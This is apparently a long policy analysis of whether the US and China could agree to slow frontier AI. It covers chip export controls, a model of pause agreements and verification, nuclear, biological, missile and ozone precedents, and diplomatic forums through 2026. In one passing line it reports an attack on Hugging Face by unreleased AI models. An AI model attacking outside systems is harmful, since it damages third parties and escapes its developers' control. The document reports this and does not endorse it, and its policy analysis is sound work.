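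The September essay also says an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. The lead is only six to nine months. If democracies cannot slow down by more than that, they can gain the extra year or two only by widening the lead or persuading China to slow down too. Amodei's plan therefore depends on coordination with China more than its place as the third step suggests. For frontier AI, China is the most important country to include, but Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to his approach more broadly, arguing that a system excluding much of the world would struggle to achieve either verification or legitimacy.

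*America First*, an online essay responding to the employees' letter, considers whether the United States could slow down without a treaty. If Chinese developers progress mainly by copying American models, they would slow down too. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. It also suggests that companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would deprive Chinese developers of models to copy, but it would do little about accidents inside the companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by unreleased models.

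### Export controls as a lead and as a bargaining chip

The main tool for widening the lead is export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to this hardware the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The United States introduced broad controls in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes them to a change in American thinking, from preventing anyone from misusing AI to keeping China from reaching AGI first.

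According to IFP, the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power but only about a tenfold advantage in the computing power each country can use. IFP attributes the difference to four ways China gets computing power from abroad. Washington has approved sales of powerful chips such as the H200, smugglers bring in others, chipmakers such as TSMC may be producing chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers rent American chips in third countries. The White House says Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

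IFP wants Congress to restrict the most advanced chip exports by law, require chips to report their location, and press allies to stop selling China any immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on chips. It also wants a registry of chip sales and much better protection for model weights. A thief who copied the weights of the best American model could erase the lead at once, however strong the chip controls were.

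Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to rent out "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the estimated capacity of the Horinger site.

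The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. At the same time, BIS formally repealed most of the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, including its controls on some model weights.

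A government can also relax controls in exchange for concessions, and the Trump administration has treated them partly as an issue in its relations with Beijing. The new rule became public on the day the president left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, though BIS is part of the Commerce Department. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between relaxing the controls in a deal with China and enforcing them firmly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between.

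Export controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them, and relaxing them shortens its lead. Amodei avoids this dilemma by refusing to trade the controls, but Washington then needs something else to offer. The dilemma is worst if Washington offers chips in exchange for a pause, because the extra chips would help China catch up quickly if it broke the agreement.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

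Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November, calculates how much time a leader would have. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes his scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, a proposal for a US–China pause. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed covers this distance in 18 months. The follower's progress is:

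dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a_B. The follower's research capacity grows at rate γ. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, but four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) measures how much the follower's AI speeds up the follower's research, and it rises tenfold as F_B goes from 0 to 1. The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, which closes a share δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

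A follower that keeps pace through diffusion slows down when the leader halts, because there is less and less left to copy. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed a and the initial gap is G, it catches up in a time of ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the diffusion rate and u = δG/a is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from own research at the moment of the halt. This time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times the lead, measured in time. The multiple is close to 1 for a follower that copies almost nothing and about 2 when u is 3.9, in which case a six-month lead would give the leader about 12 months.

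Those 12 months are an input to the full model. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the scenario and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. By this calculation, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, though nobody has measured either figure. If the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

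### When an agreement can hold

In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models and continue safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but data centers keep growing, so a covert project would progress faster the later it began. Gan finds that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who take ten months to find a covert project would therefore find it before the follower caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

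Gan calls the time left to act the response window. For a follower's covert project, it is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. He then asks when both countries would voluntarily pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, each country values its survival at 1 and sole control of AI at 4, and the two share control equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. After subtracting development costs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and a covert project that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the country running it. A race is worth 1.0 to each country and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6, so a country that discovers cheating will restart its own work.

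A cheater therefore gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. If monitoring would expose a covert project at an average rate of m times per month, the chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window requires a higher rate to reach the same chance. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so m can be at most 0.056. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.89 months for the chance of discovery to reach 32 percent.

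In general, both countries must satisfy this condition:

ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w ≤ (C − R)/η

C is the value of cooperation, T of successful cheating and R of a race, and η is the cost of monitoring per unit of m. The left side is the monitoring needed to deter a country, and the right side is the most a country will pay. Strictly, the larger of the two countries' left sides must not exceed the smaller of their right sides. The follower's window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and voluntary cooperation then stops being possible. The date moves a great deal with the inputs:

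| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
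| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, which weakens the temptation to cheat and raises what each country will pay for monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the example ends at month 31.8 for a different reason. The pause is due to last 36 months, so by month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

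A follower with equal compute, still six months behind, would catch up in only 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for an agreement to at least begin. Trading chips for a pause could therefore be self-defeating unless the side receiving the chips also accepts closer inspection.

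A wider lead gives the leader more time to respond if the follower cheats on an agreement. But if it also raises the leader's expected share of control in a race, the follower gains less by cooperating and has more reason to cheat. When that share is 60 percent, cooperation lasts only until month 2.9. IFP's strategy of extending the lead before making a deal could therefore make cheating easier to catch but also make the rival harder to satisfy.

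### Testing the dates

Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and control. He also chose the price of monitoring. Month 18.9 therefore only illustrates how the calculation works, and negotiators should not plan a treaty around it.

One input looks too favorable. In the example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, but China has between a tenth and a seventh of America's compute. Gan also tests followers at 7 and 18 percent, with correspondingly less diffusion, and cooperation lasts until months 8 and 2.5 respectively. China's share falls between the two, so if Chinese developers used their compute as well as American ones and put the same share into research, the agreement would fail within the first eight months. They may be less efficient or divide their chips among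 more companies, and either would give the leader more time.

Gan's standard for deterrence is also weak. It requires only that cheating be unprofitable on average, and at the minimum level of monitoring a covert project would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, the figure would be 51 percent at the start of the pause. A government that feared permanent defeat would be unlikely to accept those odds.

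The model assumes the follower would have a fixed 12 months to respond to American cheating. This window may matter most to Beijing, since the United States has more compute and better models. If the window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4. But the model may exaggerate the danger from the follower. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during the freeze, yet the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the end of the scale first. The follower's cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead lets it do lasting damage.

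Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out the security risk. Inspectors who can see a data center well enough to detect a covert project may also learn how to attack it or steal from it. If that risk were as great a burden on each side as the monitoring, the total burden would double, and no agreement could start.

The most serious problem is the level of risk the example assumes. It uses a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind it implies 80 percent. At that level, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement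 lasts only until month 0.1. Growing compute shortens the time to respond whatever the exact numbers, but the agreement lasts a year and a half only if the risk is neither too high nor too low.

### Slowing down while the follower races

The model also tests what happens when the leader slows down alone. Because diffusion fades, the leader does not need to move fast to stay ahead. It could cut the share of its compute spent on research from 50 percent to about 0.86 percent and keep its lead. At 0.5 percent, with a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. This supports the intuition in *America First*, but staying ahead is different from being safe. Gan compares the risk of a catastrophe anywhere in the world under several policies:

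| What the leader does while the follower races | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives the compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives the research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
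| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |

If the follower is ignored, capping monthly risk reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent in the table's middle column. The cap does not slow the leader much until late, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then catches up at a high level of capability, with safety knowledge that has grown half as fast, and its contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Requiring companies to use older models for research has a similar effect. A steady limit on research avoids this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

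This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends once either country reaches the top of the scale, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect the world. Under that assumption, slowing the leader prolongs the period in which both countries are dangerous. The right-hand column assumes instead that the follower remains dangerous until it also reaches the top. There, the cap makes no visible difference, and the rule on older models helps slightly. Gan's warning about domestic rules is therefore much less general than it first appears.

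IFP's version of pacing would let companies move resources to either customers or safety, and the pauses show that this choice matters. In Gan's model, giving the compute to customers barely reduces the risk and lets the follower overtake, while putting the research share into safety cuts the risk by almost two-thirds. Most of that benefit disappears if the follower stays dangerous after the leader finishes. But if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the risk after a safety-focused pause falls from 94 to 47 percent. The leader could publish much of its safety research without waiting for a treaty.

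## What earlier offers by a leading power achieved

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up and put the industry behind them under an international agency. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes this as the first time diplomats had tried to place a scientific discovery under worldwide control. The attempt failed. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Later American initiatives on biological weapons, missiles and the ozone layer led to treaties, though the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty.

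### An agency to own the atom

The plan began with five consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, which reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The consultants thought inspectors alone could not enforce a ban, because most of the steps in making fuel for a power plant are also steps in making a bomb.

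*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to produce bomb material. Countries could do less dangerous work under license. Any government that ran a dangerous plant of its own would break the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could seize theirs. The report estimated that the first government would then need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other countries that year to respond.

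The consultants wanted to leave the order of concessions to the negotiators, since spelling it out would imply distrust of the Soviet Union. Acheson's committee insisted on spelling it out. One member, the science administrator Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger.

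The consultants therefore sorted American secrets by when others would need them. The United States would reveal some theory during the talks so that other delegations could follow the discussion. It would reveal practical methods as the Authority took over each activity, starting with uranium mining, and could keep weapons research secret until a late stage. Governments would negotiate the dates for handing over plants and bombs. The existing plants would stay on American soil, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed.

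### Punishment, the veto and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought the consultants' plan would only warn of violations, so he added penalties. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. Baruch argued that a country that had prepared in secret might have a bomb well within 12 months of seizing a plant, which left no time for debate.

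Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the penalties. Acheson considered the veto irrelevant because cooperation at the UN would collapse anyway if a great power broke the treaty. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace added that the other countries could then go to war without the Council's permission. The veto mattered a great deal to Moscow because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Washington had also insisted on a veto a year earlier because it would not let others order American troops into battle. Wu cites a historian's view that Baruch's demand let the Soviets reject the plan over the veto without arguing about how to control atomic plants.

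Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. A UN committee would then work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, and the Soviets conceded that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control.

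The order of steps in the American plan also favored the United States. Baruch wanted the Authority to start with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the survey and lost little. Wallace complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the plan required them to show both at once.

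At the end of December the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council sent the matter back for more talks. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as dead by early 1947. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

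### Whether a better offer could have worked

Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the consultants believed in their plan, but that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They also cite a historian who thinks Baruch designed his version of the plan as propaganda. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. His statement is consistent with either a sincere offer on strict terms or a ploy. But the United States also tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll that month, and never said exactly when it would stop making bombs.

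Sources also disagree about whether any offer could have succeeded. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that success might have prevented the Cold War. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. The evidence about Stalin favors their view. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

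Inspection was also more dangerous for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Several American generals favored a preventive war, and inspectors would have found the targets that American planners had great difficulty locating.

American officials also overestimated their lead. Their estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years, but the Soviets tested one three years after Baruch's speech. Wu believes this error encouraged Washington to think it could insist on its own terms. The Commission's scientists found no reason to think effective control impossible, so technical feasibility was not the obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the more general lesson that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. An American offer on AI that kept every export control in place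 until the last stage would have the same defect.

### Biological weapons: restraint without inspectors

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks and limited its research to defense. It gave up little, because its armed forces saw limited use for these weapons and its nuclear arsenal already deterred attack. It hoped to discourage other countries from building a cheap weapon that could kill on a huge scale. The renunciation also helped negotiations that had stalled because the Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. Moscow dropped that demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

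The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action, as Baruch had feared. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

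Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were merely hiding their program better. The United States really had shown restraint, but it failed to reassure the people it most needed to reassure because they could not verify this. It could tolerate that failure because it did not need biological weapons. It would lose much more if it gave up frontier AI and China did not.

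### Missiles: from satellites to factory gates

The Soviet Union resisted inspectors for decades. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a ban on all nuclear tests differed only in the number of inspections allowed each year (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and continued testing underground.

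In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses and freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The United States gave up the option of a nationwide missile defense and accepted about 1,700 launchers against about 2,350 for the Soviets. In return, it got a ceiling on a Soviet force that was growing while its own was not. Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to hide its launchers. Agreement was possible because both could already survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had to give up a monopoly or let in foreign inspectors.

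Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, and SALT did not limit warheads. The United States had already begun putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union followed within a few years, and both arsenals grew rapidly under the freeze. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits SALT with preparing the way for later cuts, but those did not come for another 15 years, until a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race and accepted inspectors.

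The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. American inspectors lived near a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A 1991 treaty extended on-site inspection to long-range missiles. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

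### Ozone: a limit the leading producer could profit from

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American manufacturers preferred a worldwide rule to further limits that applied only to them. DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, did not yet have substitutes ready for most uses, but in 1986 it said it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market.

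Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they later agreed to stop almost entirely. The United States gave up a profitable but replaceable product in return for fewer skin cancers and a market for its companies' more expensive chemicals. American officials calculated that the benefits would exceed the costs even if no other country joined. So the United States had no reason to cheat, unlike the leader in the earlier example, which loses if it holds back alone.

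Governments report their production and trade, and members restrict trade in CFCs with nonmembers. A fund helps poorer countries pay for substitutes. Scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

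### How well the comparisons fit AI

The four technologies differ from each other in ways that matter for frontier AI:

| | Who develops it | Civilian use | What others can count | How easily it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs in 1946 | Governments | Mostly in the future | Uranium and large plants | Slowly |
| Biological weapons | Governments | Medicine uses the same skills | Very little | Easily, from a small sample |
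| Long-range missiles | Contractors working for governments | Space launch | Silos, submarines and missiles | Slowly |
| CFCs | Companies | Nearly all | Production, trade and gas in the air | Easily, with a chemical plant |
| Frontier AI | Companies | Nearly all | Chips and data centers | Very easily, once someone has the weights |

Truman could offer to hand over atomic plants because his government owned them. An American president making a similar offer today would be promising the property of companies that serve customers around the world, and would probably need Congress to pass a law. The ozone case shows that private ownership need not prevent agreement if the leading company expects to profit from a substitute. But AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell in place of more capable models. A limit might still appeal to some of them if it also bound their Chinese competitors.

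Civilian and military uses overlap in AI as they did in atomic energy, but the international ownership the consultants proposed would be far more disruptive now. They were planning for an industry that barely existed, whereas frontier AI is already a large business. An agency that owned every dangerous AI facility would own much of the world's cloud computing. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political support for an AI agency even as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them.

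The speed of AI progress makes the missile precedent less encouraging. The launcher freeze failed because both sides added warheads to their missiles, and a compute cap could fail in a similar way if better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. The Montreal Protocol handled change better because its members can tighten limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. A deeper difference, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that more nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas there is no obvious level of AI at which further progress stops being useful. Equal forces made missile limits easier to accept, but equal AI capabilities might not have the same effect on AI limits.

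The comparison with arms control works best for hardware, because inspectors can count chips as they count missiles. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a possible scheme for checking data centers with specially built hardware, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. SALT worked because negotiators set limits on things that satellites could see. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which examines how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the other country can check.

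Software is closer to biological weapons than to missiles because copies are easy to hide. Inspectors at Votkinsk could watch for new missiles, and a destroyed missile was gone. A government that agreed to delete a dangerous model could keep a copy on a few drives, much as a laboratory could keep a vial of anthrax. The government would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale or train a better one, so an agreement based on counting chips could limit both, but not the possession of existing models.

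## Choosing a forum and the first steps

The United States took its plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union directly. A leading power that wants an agreement on frontier AI can do either, or start with its allies. These forums differ in how quickly they reach a decision, how many countries accept it as fair, and whether it binds the governments whose developers could do the most harm. The United States and China together have about four fifths of the world's AI compute, so a limit on frontier AI needs both countries.

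### Bodies open to every state

Every country has a seat at the United Nations, which gives UN rules a legitimacy that no smaller group can match. China wants the UN at the center of AI governance. Washington has not endorsed that role and is wary of words like "rules" and "standards", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly argues that a few technological powers cannot run AI governance as a closed club, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese expert opinion in May 2026.

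The UN is slow, however. Its members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the Dialogue did not meet until July 2026. That session brought all 193 member states to Geneva and drew on the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel's 40 experts review evidence, and neither they nor the Dialogue can make binding rules. The United States voted against the experts when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026, by 117 votes to two.

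Open bodies can move much faster after a disaster. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that obliges governments to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border. Governments only had to send a message, which made the convention easy to accept. A similar convention for AI might pass just as quickly after a serious AI accident, if somebody had a draft ready.

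The AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 have drifted away from safety, a change reflected in their names. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. China signed the final statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined to. Still, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

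Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the science. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, told China Daily that its original purpose was to give governments a shared base of evidence. Chinese think tanks now cite the report when they argue for talks with Washington, which suggests it has achieved this to some extent.

China is also building a forum of its own. It has offered to host its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and American critics expect Beijing to use the organization to write the rules. At its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries' support lends legitimacy to rules written without Washington, but it adds little control because none of them trains models near the frontier.

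### Clubs of allies

Allies can agree more quickly and share more secrets. The network of national AI institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Its members develop common methods for testing models and try out those methods together. China is not a member. In late 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, though it still works on testing.

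The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under President Joe Biden. It legally binds countries that ratify it, and countries outside Europe may join. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and does not limit how capable a model may be. China took no part in drafting it.

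The newest club is openly directed at China. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The accord may help lengthen the American lead, but it does not commit any of the nine governments to limit its own AI.

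A club of allies can control things China needs, such as chipmaking machines, and those controls could later support an agreement. But Cai sees a security dilemma in the pursuit of technological advantage, and she warns that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks the United States had defined alone. If allies finish their testing standards before they consult Beijing, they may have to reopen them.

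Direct talks between the US and China are the best place to start on a limit on frontier AI, because two governments can decide quickly and these two control most of what a limit would cover. The weakness of such talks is their legitimacy with other countries, which matters more once an agreement needs cooperation from chipmakers in Taiwan and makers of chipmaking machines in the Netherlands. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, denies that US–China cooperation would create a "G2" that ran AI for everyone else. He would start with what the two have agreed and take it to other countries and the UN.

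### Direct talks from 2019 to 2025

Academics started the conversation. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Diplomats call such talks Track 2, because the participants are experts who cannot commit their governments. The two institutions have also published three reports on terminology, which are necessary groundwork for a treaty. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Track 2 talks with helping to prepare the first official meeting.

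Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold that meeting when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials gathered in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and, as China-US Focus had expected, produced no decisions and no joint statement. The American side called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called it professional and in-depth. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American chip controls.

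The two governments had also sent different kinds of officials. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included specialists in AI safety. China's Foreign Ministry put its department for North America in charge, instead of the officials who usually negotiate on AI. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing mainly wanted the talks to steady the relationship, while Washington wanted them to help manage a technical risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason for each side to send senior officials together with technical experts.

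In August 2024 a Chinese press release indicated that China and the US would hold a second round of talks on AI (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024), but the round did not take place under Biden. When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, however, they affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* treats this statement as a product of the Geneva talks.

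The Lima statement is the clearest agreement the two countries have reached on AI. Neither gave up much by making it, since neither military wanted a machine to launch its missiles and neither can check what the other does. The statement leaves open whether AI may warn of an incoming attack or recommend a response. A person with full control over the weapons can still start a war by trusting a machine's false warning. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides examine the chain of decisions, agree on what AI must not do at each step, and invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle.

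The Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety talks during 2025 and dealt with Beijing mainly over chips. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that year, both sides did say they would continue to cooperate on AI. In April 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview seems to have shifted the administration's approach and also worried Chinese experts, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026). Elmgren was one of three Americans who visited China late that month to discuss loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they concluded that there was a basis for a structured dialogue.

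### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times this year. They issued no joint text on AI, so each government has described the results in its own words:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | The presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that will next meet "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" that will next meet "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
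| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI, and human involvement in major military action | Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to stay under human control |

After the Beijing summit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue before the White House did. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. The protocol in the table comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who expected talks within four to eight weeks. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine.

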